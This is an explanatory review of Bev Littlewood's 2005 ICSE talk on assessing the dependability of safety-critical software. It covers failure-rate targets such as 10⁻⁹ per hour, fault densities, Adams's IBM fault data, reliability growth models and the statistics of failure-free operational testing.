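# Bev Littlewood's 2005 review of software dependability assessment

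## The 2005 talk and the question it addressed

Software dependability assessment means determining how far people can rely on a program, preferably before they use it. It matters most where a failure can kill, as in flight controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers in these industries often have a numerical target to meet, and a regulator must decide whether they have met it before the system goes into service.

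In May 2005 Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University, London, reviewed how well anyone could assess software dependability. The review, *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (2005), was an invited talk at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in St. Louis. ICSE's *Conference Program* lists it in the "State of the Art" track at 11 a.m. on 18 May. The proceedings contain a two-page note by Littlewood with the same title, described in its abstract as "a personal and rather selective view" and a brief outline of the issues. The argument is recorded mainly in the 28 slides and the programme's abstract of the talk. The slides are terse, and much of the reasoning behind them is in Littlewood's other papers.

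Littlewood trained in mathematics and statistics, co-founded City's Centre for Software Reliability in 1983 and has worked for decades on probability models of software failure. He sat on the UK Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee from 1990 to 2005, where, according to the IEEE Computer Society profile *Bev Littlewood*, he took part in the controversy over the first software-based protection system for a British power reactor.

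The talk began with a 1980s debate among engineers over whether flight control software needed a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour, and whether anyone could achieve or measure that. Littlewood's subject was measurement, which is a separate problem because a program may be that reliable without anyone being able to know it. According to the programme abstract, no method of building dependable software can guarantee success, and claims of perfection "are never believable", so someone has to assess how dependable the finished software actually is.

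### Faults, failures and how to count them

In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) use "dependability" informally for the properties that let people rely on a system, including reliability, safety, security and availability. The talk is mostly about reliability, which concerns how often a system fails.

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure occurs when an input triggers the fault and the program does something unacceptable. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if no input triggers it. Software has no parts that wear out, so every software failure results from a design fault, which is somebody's mistake. Hardware has design faults too, but until recently most of its failures came from broken components, and the classical theory of reliability developed around those.

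Three measures recur in the talk:

- The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. It suits a system that works continuously, such as flight control.
- The *mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next. If the failure rate is constant, the MTBF is its reciprocal, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means an MTBF of a billion hours.
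- The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that a system fails when something calls on it. It suits a system that spends most of its life waiting, such as the one that shuts down a reactor when other controls have let it drift into danger.

Failure rates and pfds are not directly comparable. If a reactor needs its protection system about once a year, a pfd of 10⁻³ means about one failed demand in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. That target allows failures only about a hundred times more often than a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, although the two numbers differ by a factor of a million. But the number of demands matters most to the assessor, and a tester can simulate a thousand demands without waiting a thousand years.

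### How reliable the software has to be

Most numerical requirements come from safety-critical systems, and Littlewood stressed how widely they vary. The strictest he listed was 10⁻¹² failures per hour, or one failure in about 114 million years of operation, for railway signalling and control. Flight control for airliners such as the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777 came next, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years. The primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of only 10⁻³. Surgical robots may need less still, because the human surgeons they replace have "only modest reliability".

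The railway figure deserves some caution. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) wrote only that someone had "mentioned" 10⁻¹² in connection with some railway applications. In *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, a keynote at the same conference series as the 2005 talk, Littlewood (2007) called it the "apparent requirement" of one signalling system he had seen, and added that rigorous arguments would justify very little confidence in such a claim. The figure shows what people write into specifications, but not whether anyone derived it from an analysis of risk.

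Ordinary software needs assessment as well. Littlewood gave the examples of banks and office programs. The Basel II accords, a set of international banking rules, require banks to assess their risks, including those from computer systems. Failures of office programs have a large but unknown cost worldwide. He guessed that requirements outside the safety industries would vary just as much. His "gloomy personal view" was that assessment is sometimes too difficult where it is obviously necessary, and that people don't bother with it where it is feasible.

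### Where one in a billion comes from

A requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years, makes sense for aircraft that last only thirty years when the whole fleet is counted. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life. If each aircraft flies a little over nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates about 100 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so there is roughly a one in ten chance that the fleet ever suffers this failure. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number is ten.

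That figure applies to just one critical system among many. Littlewood reached the same figure in 2007 by dividing the failure rate allowed for a whole aircraft among its critical systems. If the aircraft is allowed a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which he said airliners were already achieving, and has about 100 critical systems, each system is allowed 10⁻⁹ per hour. He remarked, "This is not as silly as it seems".

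The official number has a similar origin. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it started from the accident record. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, they caused about four per 10 million flying hours. To improve on this, the objective for all systems together became less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. The 100 is plainly a round number, but the exact figure matters little, because with only ten such conditions each would get 10⁻⁸, which is still an extraordinary level to have to demonstrate.

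The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still sets a threshold on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions.

The rule as Littlewood and Strigini cite it, however, excluded software faults. Nobody had to show a 10⁻⁹ failure rate for the software; certifiers instead looked at how the developers had worked. Littlewood and Strigini thought this exemption unreasonable because, if the number comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes. This seems right, since a limit that leaves out one cause doesn't limit the total risk of catastrophe.

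### "Software failures are systematic"

Some engineers think it makes no sense to give software a failure rate. They argue that hardware fails at random because parts corrode and crack, whereas software fails systematically. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those circumstances recur, and a program with no faults will never fail. On this view, a program's reliability is either one or zero, so probability does not apply to it.

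On the slide, Littlewood answers this with "True" but denies that the conclusion follows, because nobody knows when the fatal circumstances will occur. Littlewood had explained this in 2000 by separating two things that the word "systematic" conflates. One is the mechanism by which a fault turns into a failure, which is more or less deterministic. The other is the sequence of failures that users see over time, which is uncertain because it depends on which inputs the software receives and in what order.

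A made-up case may help. Say a protection program mishandles one particular pattern of sensor readings, and one demand in 10,000 presents that pattern. The program fails on the pattern every single time. Its pfd is still 10⁻⁴, because that is the chance that the next demand is a bad one. In general, if F is the set of inputs on which the program fails and P(x) is the probability that a demand presents input x, then

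pfd = sum of P(x) over all x in F.

F is fixed until someone changes the program, and all the randomness is in P. Reliability therefore depends on both the program and its environment, so the same code can be reliable for one user and very unreliable for another.

In practice the assessor doesn't know F either. In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) lists both unknowns, the inputs that would cause failure and the inputs that will arrive. He adds a third for programs still under repair, since an attempted fix may not work and may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if the assessor did know F, the developers could remove the faults.

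I think the simple form of the objection fails here, but a better one exists.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, attack the assumption, common in this field, that a program has the same chance of success on every run. Their first example is a program with a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times in a row, then the counter wraps round to zero and the next run is certain to fail. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and an assessor who looked only at that record would have been very confident in the program on 28 February 2020, the day before it failed.

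Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the leap-year case is a textbook sampling mistake. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, the tests must cover the dates on which people will use it. For the counter case, they cite guidance they wrote for the European Space Agency in 1997 on testing software that carries information over from one run to the next. They accept that a constant probability is sometimes the wrong model, but think it reasonable for a reactor protection system, where demands may come a year apart and one is unlikely to affect the next. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly argues that the examples don't meet the conditions for using the model.

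The replies defend probability convincingly but are less reassuring as a guide to practice, because an assessor has to know that the date matters before sampling dates, and the faults that survive into service tend to be the ones nobody thought of. Industries still disagree about statistical evaluation of software. Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts it, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not.

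### Why probability and not something else

One could accept that there is uncertainty but describe it without probability, and Littlewood's slides name two alternatives. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them, so ignorance is represented as uncommitted belief. Fuzzy and possibility theories use degrees of membership or of possibility, which need not obey the rules of probability.

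Littlewood preferred probability because its mathematics is advanced and well understood, and because safety engineers already use it. The second reason matters a lot in practice. A worked example in the FAA guidance multiplies the probability of one failure, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, by that of another, hidden failure, 4 × 10⁻³, to get 10⁻⁹ for the two together. A software figure that wasn't a probability couldn't be used in that calculation. Littlewood admitted that the probabilities can be very hard to estimate. His slide raised the question of whether the numbers would be any easier to find in the other formalisms, but left it open. He argued from convenience and familiarity, and did not try to show that the other formalisms are wrong.

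### The 1993 paper and the verdict of 2005

Much of the talk goes back to a paper that Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini submitted in 1990 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in 1993. They asked what levels of dependability the methods then available could validate for a system that relies on complex software. They concluded that none of these methods could validate "ultra-high" levels, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and that combining them would help only a little.

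In 2005 Littlewood concluded that trustworthy evaluation of software reliability is possible for many systems, "essentially those with modest requirements", but not for the most demanding ones. He said the 10⁻⁹ problem "remains unsolved, and is likely to remain so". This sounds bleaker than the 1993 abstract, which said that no solution existed "at present", but the 1993 paper had already warned against expecting better mathematics to help and attributed the problem to a shortage of evidence.

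Littlewood did not define in the slides which targets count as "modest". Sizewell B's 10⁻³ is the standard example, and later writers often credited the 1993 paper with setting a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ pfd. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 look back at the paper, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set such a limit. They wrote that how much an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence available about it and what engineers know about similar systems.

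## Evidence from earlier software: operating records and development methods

Assessing a new program would be much easier if the record of earlier programs, or of the methods used to develop them, showed what to expect. Littlewood's slides gave figures for how many faults software contains and how rarely it fails, and the two sets of figures seem hard to reconcile at first.

### How many faults programs contain

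According to Littlewood, even safety-critical industries regard one fault per thousand lines of code as first class. As an example, he cited a UK Ministry of Defence study of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, which estimated 1.4 safety-critical faults and 23 others per thousand lines. He put commercial software at about 30 faults per thousand lines. At that density, Windows XP, with 35 million lines, would contain over a million faults.

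The slides cite no study for the commercial figure. The C-130J work is better documented, but the documents don't match the slide very well. Granville and Harrison (1998) explain that the ministry decided on a detailed third-party assessment because it was about to take delivery of an aircraft full of safety-critical software. The analysts examined the code without running it. McDermid (2002), in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, put the code at about 550,000 lines and the potentially safety-critical anomalies at around 50. That is about 0.09 per thousand lines, whereas a density of 1.4 per thousand would mean 770 anomalies. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, wrote that about 1% of the anomalies in military avionics had safety implications, which also points to a figure well below 1.4.

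The same two numbers appear in a mailing-list post by Ladkin (2017), *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble*, but there 23 is the total, not the non-critical remainder. Ladkin was discussing McDermid and Kelly's paper *Software in Safety Critical Systems* (2006), which came out a year after the talk, so Littlewood's slide must have had an earlier source.

Daniels (2014), who worked on the project, recalled in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* that there were about seven categories of defect, from errors that affected flight safety down to spelling mistakes in the documents. The analysts often did their work before the suppliers had finished testing. Daniels added in a later post, *Thorough Test Suite?*, that most of the software had not been through the full verification that the aviation standard requires. The average of 23 anomalies per thousand lines is therefore a poor guide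 to how many faults were left when the aircraft entered service. German's figures also vary widely, from 4 anomalies per thousand lines to 500. In the worst program, Daniels found that the code didn't match the design and the design didn't match the requirements.

Some developers did much better than "first class". Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reported that the British company Praxis measured 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a helicopter landing system for ships, and 0.04 in a smart-card security project. But the smart-card program had 100,000 lines, so that rate still means about four defects.

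### How rarely programs fail

A program with many faults does not necessarily fail often. Littlewood's first example was Windows, whose mean time between failures rose from 300 hours with Windows 95 and 98 to about 3,000 hours, even though the program had grown and presumably had more faults. The slides do not give a source for these figures or define failure, so the tenfold improvement is only a rough indication. The improvement also started from a low level, and even 3,000 hours is only about four months of continuous running.

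The figures for cars and aircraft are far better. Littlewood cited an estimate by Ellims that software caused no more than five deaths and about 300 injuries a year in the UK, or about 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ harmful failures per hour. He suggested a rate of "say 10⁻⁷" for each system in the car. The overall rate implies about 1.5 billion hours of driving a year, or only 50 hours for each of Britain's roughly 30 million vehicles. That seems too low, and if people drove more, the true rate was lower still. The estimate leaves out failures that hurt nobody.

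For avionics, Littlewood cited Shooman's estimate, again about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for each system. This appears to be the analysis of FAA records that Littlewood and Strigini described in 2000, which gave a range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. It covered only systems whose failures had led the FAA to issue an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition. Leaving out systems with no such failures raises the estimated failure rate, while unreported failures lower it. Littlewood and Strigini called the estimate tentative and stressed how hard it was to get trustworthy data from the records.

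Later experience suggests a somewhat better figure. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* inferred from Boeing's accident statistics that the critical computers in aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Demonstrating this rate took hundreds of millions of hours of operation, and the rate is still ten times the 10⁻⁹ that certifiers ask for in a critical system.

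### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

A program can contain thousands of faults and still be reliable if most of them rarely cause a failure. The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams, who in 1984 published an analysis of faults that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. IBM charged customers by machine usage, so Adams's data covered both how much people had used the software and what had gone wrong. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that few other data sets include both.

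Adams found many faults that each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such rare faults can show up within a year when 5,000 machines are in use, because together they accumulate that much running time.

Littlewood's accounts differ on how many faults were of this kind. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about one third, but the 2005 slides say "more than 60%". One third seems to be right. Ladkin (2005) also took that figure from Adams, for faults that appear less than once in 5,000 years (60,000 months). Adams grouped the faults by frequency, and the next group, at roughly 1,600 years, held a little over a quarter of them. The two groups together make up just over 60%, which may be where the larger figure came from. Littlewood repeated the larger figure in 2007 and pointed out that Adams could count only reported faults, so the true share of very rare ones might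 be higher.

Suppose a program contains a thousand faults, each of which appears once in 5,000 years. Together they cause one failure every five years, which most users would accept. A single fault that appears every five years would reduce reliability as much as all thousand combined. Windows could therefore gain faults and still fail less often if its developers removed the few that caused most of the failures.

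For a critical system, even one such fault can be too many. One failure in 5,000 years, or about 44 million hours, is a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failure is dangerous, that one fault's rate is about 23 times the limit set by a requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet that flies 100 million hours would probably encounter the failure about twice.

### Why a good record does not carry over

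Littlewood concluded from this evidence that some large programs are very reliable, but nobody can assume that a particular new one will be. The good figures for cars and aircraft became available only after very long use, but a regulator has to decide before that use begins.

Even an established record of reliability can be a poor guide to future reliability. Telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

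To apply the record of earlier programs to a new one, an assessor has to treat them all as members of one population. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the earlier programs may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the new one may differ from them in some important respect. Ruling out such a difference would take a convincing measure of similarity between programs, between the processes that produced them and between the problems they solve, and no such measure existed. They asked, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

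Engineers in other fields can often rely on continuity. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes, for example, will normally hold 40. But a program that works on the inputs 1,000 and 1,002 may fail on 1,001, so success in similar cases is weak evidence that software will work in a new one. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of how a seemingly small change in use, here from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, can have a catastrophic effect on software.

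Littlewood and Strigini then asked how much a good record would prove if similarity were no obstacle. Imagine a development method that succeeds with the same unknown probability p on every project, where success means that the product meets its ultra-high reliability target. An assessor starts out ignorant, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees n successes in n projects. The probability that the next project succeeds is

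(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After five successes in five trials, the estimated probability that the next trial succeeds is 6/7, or about 86%. After ten straight successes it is 92%, and after twenty, 95%. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes without a failure.

The effect of the remaining doubt on a reliability claim is easy to underestimate. Suppose the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, leaving a one in twelve chance that the new product misses its target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If a product that misses typically fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, that chance alone adds about 8 × 10⁻⁸ to the expected failure rate, or some 80 times the target.

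The doubt remaining after ten successes depends on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another common way of representing ignorance, gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, and reduces that doubt from one in 12 to one in 22. An assessor who began with great faith in the method would have even less doubt, but the confidence would come mostly from that faith, and another success would add almost nothing to it. Littlewood and Strigini thought such faith was rarely justified, because software engineers had made so many strong claims for their methods on little evidence. They also considered their own calculation optimistic, since successive projects are seldom alike. Assessors would also have to establish that the earlier projects were successes, which for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour could take longer than the products' working lives.

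### From good practice to a failure rate

Developers can also offer evidence of how carefully they worked. Littlewood called this process evidence "very weak" as support for a claim about the finished product. He said some evidence linked development processes to the number of faults, but not much linked them to the failure rate.

The C-130J analysis illustrates the first link. The one program in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed to make code easier to check, had a much lower defect rate than the average Ada program, which did much better than the average C program. But according to Daniels, the suppliers varied so much that the best C program did better than the average Ada program.

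Estimating a failure rate from a fault count is harder because faults differ so much in how often they appear, as Adams's data show. A program with a hundred faults that each appear once in 5,000 years on average fails about once in 50 years. If one of those faults appears every month instead, the program fails about twelve times a year, which is about 600 times as often with the same number of faults.

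Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) modelled development as a series of phases in which people introduce or detect faults, and used a company's project data to estimate how many faults remained at release. An assessor can turn this estimate into a bound on reliability by assuming the worst-case failure rate for each fault. A fault with failure rate r has a probability of e^(−rT) of causing no failure in T hours of use. If developers remove every fault that causes a failure, the fault's expected contribution to the later failure rate is r × e^(−rT), which never exceeds 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72. N original faults therefore contribute at most N/(eT).

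With ten faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Even with only one fault, it would take nearly 400 million hours of use to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Knowing the number of faults therefore helps, but a very long period of operation is still needed.

### Certifying without a number

Industry standards nevertheless rely heavily on process evidence. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers mainly cite the standards they followed to show that safety-critical software is fit for use.

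DO-178B, the 1992 aviation guidance, sorts software into levels A to E according to how much harm a failure could do. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, calls for the most rigorous work. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) and recommends practices for each. It also gives reliability figures for each level. For a system that works continuously, SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

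Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2000 that there was no evidence that following the recommended practices delivers the corresponding reliability. In 2011 they found it "astonishing" that the users of IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed on what reliability a developer could claim after following the practices for a given safety integrity level.

A non-binding, informative annex to IEC 61508 offers a statistical method for software with an operating history. Daniels and Tudor report that a SIL 4 claim for a continuously operating system requires 4.6 billion hours without failure for 99% confidence. That is 46 times the hours a fleet of a thousand aircraft might fly in its lifetime.

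DO-178C, the aviation guidance that replaced DO-178B in 2011 with minimal changes to the core text, avoids the problem by attaching no failure rate to its levels, and it warns that developing software to a given level does not imply one. Its drafters did not trust the methods for predicting reliability from development data enough to give guidance on them.

German's data also cast doubt on whether the stricter levels reduce the number of faults. Level A requires more extensive testing than level B, but static analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between them. German concluded that testing does not remove the faults that static analysis finds. But Daniels recalled that the analysts often started before testing was complete. If so, the extra tests may not yet have affected the anomaly rates.

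Daniels and Tudor defend certifying software without a numerical reliability estimate by citing its service record. They wrote in 2022 that, in nearly thirty years of passenger service, nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements correctly. Where software did contribute to accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they say it had met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. They argue that the industry should concentrate on getting requirements right.

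Other defenders of the aviation approach borrowed Littlewood and Strigini's own argument, saying that DO-178B was right not to require 10⁻⁹ because nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this conclusion in 2011. They replied that people who disagree about which practices give better assurance are really disagreeing about how often the resulting systems will cause accidents, which is a question of probability. They thought it useful to know when there are only limited grounds for confidence in a system, because society can then decide to accept the system with limited confidence, set a less stringent target for its early life, or not use it. They wanted this to be an open decision about acceptable risk, not one that overstates the technical evidence.

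The accident record is strong evidence that the whole system of building and operating airliners works. It is weaker evidence for DO-178B in particular, because airliners also depend on backup systems, trained pilots and cautious design, and there is no comparable fleet built without the guidance. The record also excludes errors in requirements, although passengers need protection from those too. Littlewood and Strigini seem right that a regulator who approves a system has made a judgement about its failure rate, whether or not anyone writes the number down. Littlewood recalled in 2007 that a regulator had once told him that he believed the A320's flight control system met the 10⁻⁹ figure.

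Better data could settle some of this, but they have been slow to appear. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called the failure to document two decades of experience an important missed opportunity. Nichols (2020) published data from 35 projects in three organisations and used them to estimate the costs and benefits of static analysis during development. Such data strengthen the evidence linking development methods to faults. To link those methods to failure rates, researchers would also have to follow the finished programs into service and record how much people used them, as IBM did for Adams.

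## Evidence from testing the program itself

Operating records and development methods mostly provide evidence about other programs. Somebody has to run a new program to find out how often it fails. Littlewood called statistical methods based on operational testing "the only means of direct evaluation of reliability". In operational testing, people run the program on inputs that match the statistics of real use and record every failure. The method is direct because the tester observes failures instead of inferring them from faults or good practice.

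### Inputs and oracles

Test inputs have to be statistically representative of operational use. If one demand in 10,000 will present a certain pattern of sensor readings, about one test in 10,000 should present it. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that aircraft and nuclear engineers had long been able to simulate operation accurately. The use of office software is harder to simulate because a new product often changes how people work, so the pattern of use that testers copied may soon be out of date. The result also applies only to the environment that the tests imitate, because nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

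The tester also needs an oracle, a means of deciding whether each output is acceptable. Anyone can recognise a crash, but a slightly wrong flight control command is much harder to spot, and nobody can check tens of thousands of outputs by hand. If the oracle misses failures, the program will look more reliable than it is.

### Predicting from past failures

Most programs fail during testing, and their developers try to fix each fault as it appears. A reliability growth model uses this history to estimate how reliable the program has become. Testers record how long the program runs before each failure. The assessor then fits a statistical model to these times, which usually get longer, and extrapolates to predict the time to the next failure.

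In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli gave a simple example using data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and finally 0.00077. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these numbers, which amounts to assuming that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. The line predicts 0.00006 for the next step.

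That prediction looks too optimistic. It requires a twelvefold improvement from a single repair, although each of the last three repairs had cut the probability by less than half. Other models might fit better, but Littlewood warned that none can be trusted in advance.

Assessors can check the predictions as they go. Before each failure, a model predicts the median time until it occurs, so about half of the actual times should be longer than predicted. If three quarters of them are shorter, the model is too optimistic for this program, and the assessor can correct for the bias or choose another model. Littlewood said in the talk that people could generally get trustworthy results this way, and know that they were trustworthy. But the check only covers levels of reliability that the program has already reached, so it can't show that the trend will continue for another factor of a million.

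### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini applied a growth model to failure data from the testing of a command and control system. They estimated the mean time to the next failure at several points and compared it with the total time spent on testing so far. Some of their results, converted from seconds, were:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
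|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 hours | 4.8 minutes | 22 |
| 70 | 4.5 hours | 7.3 minutes | 37 |
| 100 | 11.7 hours | 12.9 minutes | 54 |
| 130 | 20.7 hours | 17.6 minutes | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After nearly 21 hours of testing and 130 failures, the program's mean time to failure was still only about 18 minutes.

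This was one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini had seen the same pattern consistently in their other data. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Those that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. At the extreme, faults like the ones Adams found appear once in 5,000 years. A better model would not help, because a reliable program produces few failures to learn from.

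Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight if their straight-line trend continued to that point. The program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Growth models have another weakness that matters even when the target is modest. Most of them assume that repairs work, or average out the ones that don't. But a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and the failures recorded before the repair give no evidence about it. The British nuclear industry therefore treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch.

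### When nothing goes wrong

The best possible result of testing the finished program is no failures. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence this result would justify.

Suppose the program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ. The probability that it survives a test of length t₀ is then e^(−λt₀). An assessor who starts out ignorant can treat every value of λ as equally plausible, which is called a flat prior. After a test with no failures, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀), so high failure rates now look unlikely. To find the chance of surviving a further time t, the assessor averages e^(−λt) over this density:

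P(no failure in a further time t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million hours. For the median time to failure to be 10⁹ hours, the test has to last 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

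The same formula applies to the fleet of 1,000 aircraft that together fly 100 million hours in their lifetime. For a 90% chance that the fleet never suffers a particular failure, the assessor would need 900 million failure-free hours, nine times the fleet's lifetime total.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior was "rather unrealistic", and an assessor usually knows something about a program beforehand. They therefore worked out what someone would have to believe before a short test for it to be enough. In their example, the requirement is a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, and the program has run for 10³ hours without failing. One set of prior beliefs that makes this sufficient gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving for 10⁶ hours, which the test raises to 50%. Another suitable set starts at 49.9%. The assessor therefore has to be almost as confident before the test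 as the requirement demands, and the test adds very little.

### Counting demands

For a system that acts only on demand, testers measure a test's length in demands. If a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p and the demands are independent, it survives n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a pfd of 10⁻³, the chance of surviving 4,600 demands is about 1%. An assessor who sees 4,600 representative demands without a failure can therefore claim, with 99% confidence, that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³. Claiming 10⁻⁴ with the same confidence requires 46,000 demands, and each further factor of ten requires ten times as many. For a system that operates continuously, Littlewood wrote that 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours requires 46,000 failure-free hours of testing.

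At one simulated demand per minute, 4,600 demands take just over three days and 46,000 take about a month. Engineers ran a statistical test of this kind on the primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2022 that the testing had demonstrated the required pfd of 10⁻³ with high confidence, but it came after the regulator had licensed the system. The earlier tests were intensive but weren't statistically representative of real demands, so nobody could calculate a pfd from them.

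The demonstration can still succeed after one failure if nobody changes the program, but the same calculation then requires about 6,600 demands instead of 4,600. This rarely helps much with a safety-critical system, because the developers will want to repair the fault, and the count then goes back to zero.

### What faster computers change

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion as Littlewood and Strigini with a different argument. They started from a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

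Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They doubted this would help much, since slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second.

In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini were more hopeful about testing speed. Computers had become so much faster and cheaper that testers could run very large numbers of tests on emulators, programs that imitate the target hardware. This was one reason they denied having set a fixed limit.

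Requirements have also become stricter. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system for a proposed British reactor, the EPR, needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B's protection system as a whole. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion demands. At one second per simulated demand, that would take 146 years on one emulator but under two months on a thousand. The computing no longer looks impossible, but extra tests can't reveal a failure that the oracle doesn't recognise. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle and the test harness (the equipment that feeds in the inputs and collects the outputs) are completely trustworthy.

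### Tests that are not independent

The calculations for demands also assume that the outcome of one test does not affect the chance of failure in the next. This may be false, because bad weather can expose an aircraft to a series of difficult inputs, and one failure can corrupt a program's memory and cause others.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the case of an assessor who is not quite sure that tests are independent. Their model has one parameter for the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and another for the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If the second parameter is one, the program either passes every test in a run or fails every test. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then have a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many tests were run.

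Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that outcomes clustered in this way, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with their beliefs. At first, this lower bound was close to the confidence calculated by assuming independent outcomes. As failure-free tests accumulated, the confidence based on independence rose towards certainty, while the lower bound peaked and then fell towards zero.

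Confidence can fall even as a program passes more tests, because a long run without failures may mean that the testing is flawed. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ meets a target of 10⁻⁴, but it should still fail about ten times in a million demands. If it never fails, the assessor should start to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. A program with no faults would also never fail, but the assessors in this example gave that possibility no weight. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that allowing for it brings the two figures much closer together.

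In a 2022 follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao found that seeing a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence in the software than seeing none. This makes sense if the failures are isolated, since they show that the oracle can detect a failure and that one failure doesn't always lead to another.

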